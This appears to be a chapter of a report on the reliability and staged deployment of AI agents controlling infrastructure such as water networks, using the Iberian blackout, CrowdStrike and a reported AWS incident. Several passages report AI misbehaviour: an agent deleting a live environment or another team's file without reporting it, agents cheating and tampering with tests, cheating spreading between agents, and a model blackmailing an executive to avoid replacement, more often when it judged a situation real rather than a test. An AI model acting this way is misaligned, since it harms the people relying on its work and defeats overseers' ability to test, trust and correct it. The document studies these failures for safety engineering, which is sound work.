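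The problem was too much voltage. Grid operators can lower it by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils, and raise it by disconnecting them. Either action can be reversed, and Spain's operators did this several times that day. The Spanish government's inquiry lists eight reactors that they disconnected between 12:04 and 12:24, when oscillations had pulled the voltage down in places. As the voltage recovered, they connected five, including three of those eight, between 12:26 and 12:28. For example, they disconnected the reactor at Peñaflor at 12:21 and reconnected it at 12:27.

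At 12:32 the voltage began to rise again across the whole network. At the Olmedilla substation it rose from 413 to 428 kilovolts in 57 seconds. At that rate it would have gone from 413 kilovolts to Spain's upper limit of 435 in under a minute and a half.

The timeline below comes mainly from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The last entry is based on Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

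| Time | Seconds elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltage begins to rise |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | Plants near Granada disconnect, with a loss of 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | 77 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
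| 12:33:21 | 81 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

When the rise began, Spain had connected about 58% of its reactor capacity. The rest was available in principle, but people had to decide to use it and switch it by hand, and they could not do so in time. An action that was easy to reverse at 12:27 was effectively irreversible at 12:33. Other remedies were slower still. In the half hour before the collapse, the grid operator asked another power plant to start up, but it was not expected to be ready until about 15:00.

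Automatic protection was fast enough but designed for a different emergency. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that both countries' defence plans disconnected customers as intended, but the plans mainly addressed a shortage of generation, which lowers frequency. They had no effective response to plants switching themselves off one after another because of high voltage. To meet the timing condition, a recovery action must therefore be fast and also work on the failure that occurs. This also matters for the conventional fallback that takes over from an agent.

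Recovery took over 600 times as long as the collapse. Spain's transmission system was fully back at about 04:00 the next morning, more than 15 hours later. Several attempts to restart regions from their own power plants failed, and the operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas.

The expert panel recommends that operators automate their reactors, so the collapse could also be read as a case for more automation on grids. But a reactor that connects itself when the voltage passes a fixed limit is a simple device that engineers can test thoroughly. The last phase of the collapse took about five seconds, perhaps long enough for one answer from a language model. An agent might have been more useful in the half hour before, when there was still time to notice that the remedies for the oscillations were pushing the voltage up.

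The Iberian blackout is also evidence against the premise that one failure does little harm. Engineers use the term blast radius for how much damage one failure can do before something stops it. In the online shop, a canary with 5% of the visitors could spoil at most 5% of the orders. The plants that disconnected near Granada supplied 355 megawatts, about 1.4% of the 25,184 megawatts of demand in mainland Spain at the time. Their loss removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose and other plants disconnected, which raised it further. They did not cause the blackout by themselves, since the voltage was already rising and smaller plants had already dropped out. But the size of the Granada failure gave no useful upper bound on the damage.

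The rough formula for harm in the previous section assumes that damage stays within the activity where it began and grows steadily. Both assumptions can fail on a stressed grid. A water network allows more time to respond because its tanks hold hours of supply, but a pressure wave from a closing valve will travel into districts that were not part of any trial.

### The AWS interruption of December 2025

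Cloud companies try to limit how far failures spread by dividing their services into regions that are supposed to fail separately. One of the few well-known incidents involving an AI agent in such a system stayed within one region. The cause of that incident is disputed.

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives only an approximate date. The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. It said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes. The agent decided it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.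 Several employees told the Financial Times that this was at least the second time in recent months that an AI tool had been at the centre of a disruption. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon disputed nearly all of this. In its public reply, it attributed the interruption to a misconfigured role (wrongly set access permissions) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions while computing, storage and databases kept running, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It called the claim of a second event entirely false. Amazon also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the employee concerned had broader permissions than expected. In the public reply,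 Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't give its duration or say whether Kiro had deleted anything.

If Amazon is right, the fault lay in a permission rather than in Kiro's software, so Amazon could have tested the software thoroughly and still had this interruption. Changing a permission is a kind of release that is easy to overlook. The remedy would be to review changes to access as strictly as changes to code. Amazon did something close to this when it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

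If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent's choice of method was also part of the problem. Deleting and rebuilding an environment can be a sensible way to fix a test system, but in a live system it interrupts service until the rebuild is finished. A company that accepts this explanation would want a control outside the agent that blocks destructive commands, or requires a second person to approve them, even when the agent's permissions allow them.

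The two explanations are compatible. The permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent, if the reports are accurate, chose it. Amazon is right that a person could have done the same, but that doesn't address how likely a person would be to do it. An engineer can hold excessive permissions for years without deleting anything, partly because the engineer knows what the system is for. An agent that tries many ways to finish a task is more likely to come across a destructive action that its permissions allow. Anyone who replaces people with agents should therefore expect old mistakes in access control to start causing problems.

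Rollback would have helped little under either explanation. There is no sign that a new version of Kiro caused the failure, and returning to an earlier version would not have restored the deleted environment. The harm was small because the affected tool only reported on costs and the failure stayed in one region, both of which resulted from design decisions made before the incident.

### One file and 8.5 million machines

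The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 had no such boundary. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and watches for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it sent out a small configuration file specifying what the software should look for. The file made the software try to read a 21st item of data when it had only 20. Windows machines that loaded the file crashed, then crashed again when they restarted.

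CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, a respectable response time for a software company dealing with a night-time fault. By then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million machines had crashed, or roughly 109,000 for every minute the file was available. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

The withdrawal protected only machines that had not yet received the file. Many of the others could not run long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often one machine at a time. An operator could similarly be unable to send a correction to an agent that has disabled the network link engineers normally use to reach it.

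Defenders of rapid release can reasonably argue that CrowdStrike's mistake was to skip a staged release, a step that careful rapid releasers already take. The fault appeared within moments on almost every machine that loaded the file, so staging would have caught it. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited a few minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed and more than eight million would have been spared. The company already let customers delay new versions of the main program, but it sent configuration files to everyone at once. It later promised to stage those too. Less frequent updates would not have been obviously safer, because attackers constantly change their methods and a machine with old instructions is easier to break into.

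This seems right as an account of CrowdStrike, but it applies to AI agents only when their faults show during the first stage. Suppose ten water utilities use the same agent, and the vendor gives a new version to one more utility each week, starting in February. By the middle of April all ten have it and nothing has gone wrong. The first very hot day comes in July, when people water their gardens and demand exceeds anything the new version has handled. The new version empties the tanks in all ten cities on the same afternoon.

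The vendor could have made each stage longer, but with one trial at a time, that would mean fewer releases. A company can stage its releases and still make many a day if faults show within minutes, but if a fault might appear only in a heatwave or a hard frost, a proper first stage lasts about a year. A utility facing such faults would therefore have to release less often to use the staging that worked for CrowdStrike.

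### Many operators, one model

The ten utilities illustrate a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event brings down several things that people had assumed would fail separately. FirstEnergy's two servers failed this way when the stalled program moved from the first to the second. It can happen on a larger scale when otherwise unconnected operators buy the same product.

Reliability engineers often describe the risk with a number called the beta factor, written β, which is the share of failures that strike every unit at once. If each of *n* units fails on a given day with probability *p*, then roughly:

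chance that all fail on the same day ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

Suppose ten utilities each run an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing badly on any given day. If the agents fail independently (β = 0), the chance that they all fail on the same day is 1 in 10³⁰. If a tenth of each agent's failures come from a cause that all ten share (β = 0.1), the chance is about 1 in 10,000, or once every 27 years.

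In both cases, each utility has a failure about once every three years, and the total number of failures over a century is the same. A manager who judged the agent by one utility's records, or by the average across all ten, would therefore miss the one way in which the shared model is more dangerous.

Clustering matters because utilities depend on one another when something breaks. If one city's agent fails, its neighbours can lend crews, tankers and generators, and the vendor's engineers can give it their full attention. If agents fail in ten cities together, all ten need the same help. Equipment on a shared power grid can also do harm by reacting in the same way at the same time. Power Magazine reports that many small rooftop solar systems in Spain switched themselves off as the voltage rose, according to data from two manufacturers of the electronics that connect solar panels to the grid.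 The systems switched off to protect themselves, which together added to the imbalance on the grid.

AI agents could do something similar without any fault. Suppose several hundred utilities run the same model, give it the same electricity prices and ask it to save money. Many of the agents may start their pumps in the first minute of the cheap period. Each decision would look good in a test at a single utility.

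There is little doubt about this concentration. Pendleton and colleagues say AI investment is flowing into a handful of private companies, much as cloud computing investment did, and that several large cloud outages have since shown the danger of relying on so few. One of these outages came in October 2025, two months before the Cost Explorer interruption. Engadget reports that it lasted 15 hours at AWS and disrupted services including Alexa, Snapchat and the payment service Venmo, and that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. Even if operators choose different models, those models may still run in the same data centres.

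Sharing a model also has an advantage. The agents at ten utilities make 730,000 decisions a year between them, so a rare fault will show up sooner at one of them, and one correction can then protect the rest. Small utilities could never study an agent that closely on their own. Whether this advantage outweighs the danger depends on the timing condition, applied to the whole group. If a faulty agent overfills a tank in one city on Monday, the vendor can warn the other nine before the same thing happens to them, but if a heatwave triggers a fault in all ten cities on the same afternoon, there is no time for a warning.

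The utilities could keep more of the advantage if they did not all run the same version. Five might stay on last year's version, which has already been through a summer, while the other five try the new one. Supporting both versions costs the vendor more, and the arrangement only works if the company that supplies the underlying model keeps the old model available. It also would not protect against a weakness that both versions share.

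If an agent running a water utility fails, the last resort is for people to run the pumps themselves. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace human workers, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course. A utility that has cut its night shift might get through a one-night failure by borrowing operators from a neighboring city, but only if that city's agent is still working.

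## What tests can show about rare failures

If a utility cannot always notice or undo harm in time, it will want evidence that a new version of its agent rarely causes any. The usual evidence is a trial in which nothing goes wrong. The last two premises of the argument for rapid release are that the small trial resembles full use and that the system in use is the one the team tested. Even when both hold, a trial without failures proves less than most people would expect.

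### The rule of three

Suppose each change the water agent makes has the same small chance *p* of being harmful, independently of the others. Each change is then harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* changes are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Even a bad agent can have a clean run by luck. What the utility can work out is how bad the agent would have to be for that luck to be surprising. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%:

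(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. If the rate were any higher, *n* trials in a row would succeed less than one time in 20. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials cannot establish that.

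The water agent makes 6,000 changes in a month. If they are all harmless, the utility can rule out failure rates above one in 2,000, but that rate would still mean 36 or 37 harmful changes a year. To show a rate of at most one in 100,000, or about one harmful change every 16 months, the utility needs 300,000 harmless changes in a row, which would take 1,500 days, a little over four years. If one change during that time is harmful, the utility would need about 474,000 changes in total, which would take six and a half years.

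A vendor that replaces the agent every month restarts the count each time, so testing never shows a failure rate below one in 2,000 for any version. The monthly fixes may well improve the agent, but the utility has less and less reason to trust any particular version unless some of the evidence about the old version also applies to the new one.

The same formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, gives the chance that a canary release reveals a fault. If a fault in a new version makes one change in 10,000 harmful, a canary of 1,000 changes has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of revealing it. More than nine times out of ten, the utility would watch the canary for five days, see nothing wrong and release an agent that makes about seven harmful changes a year. To have a 95% chance of revealing the fault, the canary would have to run for 30,000 changes, or 150 days.

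If an online shop's canary release gets 50,000 visitors a day, a fault that affects one visitor in 10,000 has a 99.3% chance of appearing within a day. A pumping network makes far fewer decisions a day, so an equally rare fault is less likely to appear in that time.

These calculations also make the water agent look safer than the evidence supports, because 200 changes on one mild Tuesday share the same weather, the same demand and similar tank levels, so they are hardly 200 independent trials. If the agent's failures depend mainly on the day's conditions, a month provides only 30 trials, and 30 days without a failure are consistent with failures on about one day in ten.

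### Safety targets that testing cannot reach

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, when computers took over jobs in aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail in no more than one of a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system runs for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

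Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then looked at whether engineers could predict reliability from the rate at which they find and fix bugs. Teams that release rapidly do something close to this. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of its inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on fewer than 0.1% after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

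Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. A modest amount of testing can't establish independence either. In an example from Butler and Finelli, a system runs for 100 years without a joint failure, yet its true failure rate is hundreds of times higher than independence implies.

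A utility that has one AI model check another's decisions can estimate how often both will fail by multiplying their failure rates, but only if the failures are independent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, which makes the multiplication invalid for such agents.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by asking what a person should believe after watching a system work. For someone who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing:

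chance of no failure for a further time *t* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 30 days without a failure, this person should put the probability of a failure at 50% within the next 30 days and 92% within the next year. Anyone much more confident in the system must have other grounds. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such grounds can exist but want to see them justified.

They also found that fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Frequent faults show up first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired program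 for a long time.

The table lists some numerical targets and the failure-free record that the rule of three would require for each. The last row is hypothetical, and the other targets come from the 1993 paper and its sequel, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). A "demand" is an occasion when a safety system has to act.

| System | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean record needed |
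|---|---|---|
| Safety processor for urban trains | 1 in a trillion hours | 3 trillion hours, or 340 million years |
| Critical systems on passenger aircraft | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |
| Protection system of a proposed UK reactor (EPR) | 1 in a billion demands | 3 billion demands |
| Protection system of the Sizewell B reactor | 1 in 10 million demands | 30 million demands |
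| Water agent | 1 in 100,000 changes | 300,000 changes, or 1,500 days |

Even at the rate set for aircraft, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Aviation regulators left software faults out of the figure because they knew of no trustworthy way to measure them, and asked developers to follow good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was inadequate. They preferred the approach of the UK nuclear industry, whose guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed more safety than that, it had to come from separate equipment.

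Both papers leave room for useful testing of the water agent. Its reliability target is far looser than an aircraft's, and Butler and Finelli concede that engineers can measure even extreme reliability in a slow system if they can test it much faster than it runs. The water agent is slow. If a simulator can test one change in ten seconds, testing 300,000 changes takes about 35 days on one computer, or about eight hours on 100.

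Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that cheap computing had moved the limits on what testing can show, and they denied that they had ever set a fixed limit. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though measuring it is unlikely to be practical in every case. But when tests become cheap, the doubt shifts to whether the test set-up is faithful to real conditions and whether it can distinguish correct behaviour from failures.

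It is unusually hard to judge whether an agent has acted correctly. A test of ordinary software can check that a delivery charge is $5, but several different pumping schedules may be equally good, and a bad one may look fine for hours. Huo and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted measure of when an agent has been tested enough. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of the tests concerned matters such as security, privacy and coping with broken tools.

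### When evidence carries over to a new version

Defenders of frequent releases reasonably object that a new version usually has much in common with earlier ones. If the last 12 releases were fine and the 13th changes one sentence in the prompt, it seems wasteful to treat the agent as entirely new. Engineers in other fields do rely on history in this way. A company that changes one part of a proven pump still uses what it learned from the earlier design.

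Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 12 good releases, the chance that the next one is bad is therefore 1/14, or about 7%. Even this is optimistic for the water agent, because it assumes that the utility knows the 12 releases were good. If a good release makes at most one harmful change in 100,000, a month of use was too short to show whether any of them was good.

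Stronger evidence carries over to a changed system only if the change has small effects, which a small edit to the wording does not guarantee. Engineers must also understand how the system's parts affect one another, and the conditions of use must stay the same. In conventional software, an engineer can sometimes show that a change to a billing screen cannot affect the code that closes valves. A language model has no such separation, because a new sentence about energy bills goes into the same text as the rule about tank levels and could influence any decision the model makes.

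According to Pan and colleagues, a reliability claim needs measurements of the exact configuration deployed, so an organisation that changes the prompt, model, tools or workflow should retest whatever the change may have affected. They also count each lasting update to an agent that learns from experience as a new version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another. Ten utilities running the same version could collect 300,000 clean changes in 150 days, but results from a flat city with large tanks may be weak evidence of reliability in a hilly city with small ones.

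A utility can still save a lot of work by comparing versions on old data. Suppose the old version has its 300,000 clean changes on record. The utility gives the new version the same situations, without carrying out what it proposes, and finds that it chooses differently in 1% of them. The other 99% of its choices match changes already recorded as clean. If engineers examine the 3,000 that differ and find none harmful, the rule of three puts the harmful share of such choices below one in 1,000. Since they make up 1% of all choices, the added risk is below one in 100,000.

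That is much quicker than waiting another four years, but the bound roughly doubles, to two in 100,000. If the utility repeated the exercise for 12 monthly releases, comparing each with the one before, the bound would grow to about 13 in 100,000. The records also cover only situations that the old version's choices led to, so a new version that runs the tanks lower will get into situations that are not on record.

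A mathematical proof can also give confidence, since it covers every case without sampling. But as Littlewood and Strigini point out, it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings. If the description assumes that valves close when told to, the proof does not apply to a stuck valve. A proof also needs a precise statement of the property to be proved. "No command ever sets a pump above its rated speed" is precise enough, and a small conventional program can enforce it, but "the agent plans sensibly in a heatwave" is too vague. Proof is therefore more promising for limits placed around an agent than for the agent's own judgement.

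### How reliable agents are in tests

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues make the fullest attempt to measure the reliability of agents themselves. They argue that the usual score, the percentage of tasks an agent completes, leaves out most of what a safety engineer would want to know. For example, two agents can both score 80% even if one always fails the same fifth of its tasks and the other fails at random. Drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, they divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with 12 metrics. The table gives the main formula for each dimension.

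| Dimension | What it measures | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task turn out the same way | Average over tasks of (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed |
| Robustness | How well the agent copes with disturbances | Success rate with the disturbance ÷ success rate without it, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
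| Safety | How often, and how badly, the agent breaks its rules | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts at a task scores 1 for consistency on that task, and so does an agent that fails all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The metric is meant to be separate from ability, so constant failure gets full marks. A utility can deal with constant failure by keeping the agent away from that task. The full consistency score also includes whether the agent performs similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money.

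Under the predictability formula, an agent that claims 90% confidence and then fails loses 0.81 on that task. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because averaging it with the others could hide rare catastrophes. This is sensible, but the safety score is itself an average. Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one, so an agent that did something disastrous in one task out of 1,000 would still score 0.999.

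The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used a 165-task subset of GAIA, whose tasks involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also asked the agents afterwards how confident they were, and used a language model to judge violations.

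Reliability improved only a little over 24 months of releases, much less than accuracy did. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, so an agent that could do a task often failed when it tried again. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

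These differences between runs appeared even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it. The computers that run a model can round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are, and a tiny difference early in an answer can grow. A team therefore can't safely assume that an agent will behave as it did in testing, even when nobody has changed anything.

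Most of the agents coped well with broken tools and altered data formats. Many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, though the latest models had improved modestly. Since rewording alone can change the results, a utility that adds or changes an instruction cannot assume that earlier test results still hold for the agent's other decisions.

The newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall. They had more trouble identifying which tasks they had failed. This ability generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse. A water agent with this weakness could correctly estimate that it makes few mistakes and still be unable to tell when to call an operator.

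The safety results were more encouraging. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common problem was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Both benchmarks consist of office work, so they provide only indirect evidence about pumps. They are also far too small to measure rare failures. Attempting each of the 165 GAIA tasks five times gives 825 attempts, and even a perfect score would only put the failure rate below about one in 275. For τ-bench, the limit is one in 43. These benchmarks can therefore be used to rule out agents that are too unreliable to run a water network alone, but not to confirm that an agent is reliable enough.

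Rabanser and colleagues say that reliability matters more as an agent gets more autonomy, and that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting on its own. They suggest that organisations set minimum reliability scores for moving from a pilot to live use, but stress that good scores don't replace oversight and monitoring. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, similarly advises organisations that use agents to control infrastructure to keep measuring reliability rather than assume that a capable model makes an agent reliable.

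### Agents that pass by cheating

A broad comparison published in December 2026 includes newer models that OpenAI and Google have released since that study, but it measures only how often agents cheat. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses "cheating" to mean taking out-of-scope or forbidden shortcuts to a goal, not necessarily with an intent to deceive. Cheating is a particular problem for testers because it can make failures look like successes.

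Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

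Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a case from these tests in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Similarly, a water agent told to cut the electricity bill could run down the reserve that a city keeps for fighting fires.

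A utility that updates its agent to a different model, even one from the same company, could get an agent that behaves very differently. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen was in between at 18.6%.

The 0.8% figure counts cheating and not honest errors, so it doesn't show what share of pump changes would go wrong. An agent that misjudged demand on a hot afternoon would not raise it. Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, not as tests of physical control, and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the results harder to game, but it also makes it harder for a utility to judge how closely the tests resemble its own work. An average can also hide a high rate of cheating in one scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would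 score 0.8%.

The measured rate also depends on how carefully auditors check the runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark under three sets of instructions. When the instructions did not mention cheating, 37.1% of successful runs involved it, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. One earlier audit of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of its logs, and another in 3.4% of successful runs. The three figures cover different models and count slightly different things, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Strict instructions against cheating reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after being warned.

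If the utility's checks catch only a share *d* of harmful changes, the rule of three's bound on the failure rate rises to 3/(*nd*). With checks that catch one in ten, 300,000 apparently clean changes support an upper bound of only one in 10,000, ten times higher than if the checks caught every harmful change.

Cheating can also spread between agents, which undermines the assumption that trials are independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if that cheat had been accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

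If AI agents managing water systems in ten cities could read one another's records of successful schedules, a harmful shortcut might spread among them through those records. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this.

### Rare conditions, attackers and recognisable tests

More tests bring the measured failure rate closer to the true one only if the tests resemble real use. If they don't, a utility can run a million tests and get a precise estimate of how often the agent fails under test conditions, which may differ from how often it fails in real use.

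An agent might make harmful changes only in extreme heat, which occurs during 1% of the year. If one in 50 of its changes in that heat is harmful, the rate over the whole year is one in 5,000. At about 200 changes a day, the agent would still make nearly 15 harmful changes, all within less than four days of extreme heat. A month-long trial in April, without extreme heat, would find none of them, even if repeated 100 times. But 300 test changes under simulated extreme heat would have a 99.8% chance of revealing the fault.

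Testing rare conditions deliberately is therefore better than waiting for them to occur. Pan and colleagues recommend a version of accelerated testing, in which engineers expose an agent to errors, misleading inputs and altered surroundings to bring on failures sooner. The method is well established for mechanical parts such as beams, which come closer to breaking as the load increases. It suits software less well because, as Littlewood and Strigini observed, software usually fails from an unusual combination of events rather than too much of any one stress. The combination might be a heatwave, a frozen sensor and a pump that is out for repair. Just 20 conditions that can each be present or absent produce more than a million combinations, and the utility can test only those it has thought of including.

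Attackers make the problem worse because they choose the inputs. An input that would occur by chance once in a billion changes barely affects the ordinary failure rate, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a maintenance note or a weather bulletin. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists resistance to such attacks separately from resistance to ordinary faults, and Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their measurements.

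In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, participants tried to make 24 models break their rules. The most resistant model did so in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%. By the same formula used for the canary, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts at 0.3% each has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker would learn from each failure and might need fewer. The contest did not involve pumps, and an attacker may have trouble reaching a utility's agent at all, but a low failure rate per attempt does not protect against someone who can keep trying.

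Some models can also tell, or at least guess, that they are being tested. *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a small study, describes agents that were given an impossible programming task and often tampered with its tests to pass. In its written reasoning, Claude Opus 4 sometimes stated that it was being evaluated and sometimes that it was in real use. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the 2025 Anthropic experiments that inspired the study, the same model could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test.

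The model is now old, and what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour. But if behaviour does depend on recognising a test, tests will greatly understate the rate of harm. An agent that would make one harmful change in 1,000 in real use, but recognises 90% of tests and makes no harmful changes in those, will make one in 10,000 in testing. Running ten times as many tests will make the utility more confident in that figure without correcting it, though it is ten times too low.

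An agent would find it harder to recognise a test built from the utility's own records than an invented one, in which every tank might start at exactly 50% full and no sensor ever drifts. Conversely, an agent that has spent months in simulators might mistake a real tank for a simulated one and drain it to see what happens.

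## Staged deployment from simulator to live control

A water utility can introduce a new agent in stages by limiting its authority. The agent can start in a simulator, where an empty tank does no harm, and move gradually towards controlling live pumps as the evidence about it improves. The utility can't confine the agent to a few customers, as an online shop does with a canary release, because those customers share pipes and tanks with everyone else.

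A full sequence has eight stages: simple simulation, a digital twin, a hardware-in-the-loop test, shadow mode, advice to operators, action after approval, independent action within limits, and wider authority. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers software that learns by trial and reward, gives a shorter sequence that ends with full deployment, after the team has tested monitoring and rollback.

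CISA and its partners recommended much the same order in December 2025. They advise operators to test first on equipment built for testing, where crude models allow many quick trials, then on more realistic systems that are still separate from production, and only then on the live system. The agencies don't say how much testing is enough, so each utility has to set its own criteria. It should set them before each stage begins, because a team that has spent a year on an agent will be tempted to find its results good enough.

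### Tests without live pumps

A simple simulation of the water network might consist of a few tanks, a few pumps and one rule, that the change in a tank's volume is the water pumped in minus the water drawn out. If a pump supplies 300 cubic metres an hour and the city uses 400, the tank loses 100 an hour. This is enough to catch an agent that mixes up two tanks, misreads rainfall in inches or doesn't allow for the morning peak. The simulation is also fast, and the utility can run as many of the test changes as it likes under simulated heatwave conditions.

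However, the simulation does not model water pressure, so it cannot show that a hilltop district runs dry when a pump slows, even if the tanks are half full. Passing this stage therefore shows only that an agent can keep track of tank levels, though an agent that fails needs more work.

A digital twin is a model of one installation, kept up to date with data from it. The utility's twin would represent the city's actual pipes, the measured output of each pump and the current level of each tank. Engineers use digital twins for virtual commissioning, which means debugging control software on the model before installing it on site. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026) describes an agent that would do virtual commissioning itself.

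With a twin, the utility can test effects that depend on local geography and the order of actions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *A-CPES*, a framework for AI agents in energy systems, that a plan can end in a safe state yet break a limit on the way there. If the water agent opens a valve and then slows a pump, the pressure may be fine before and after but too high for the minute in between. The test therefore has to check every moment of the run.

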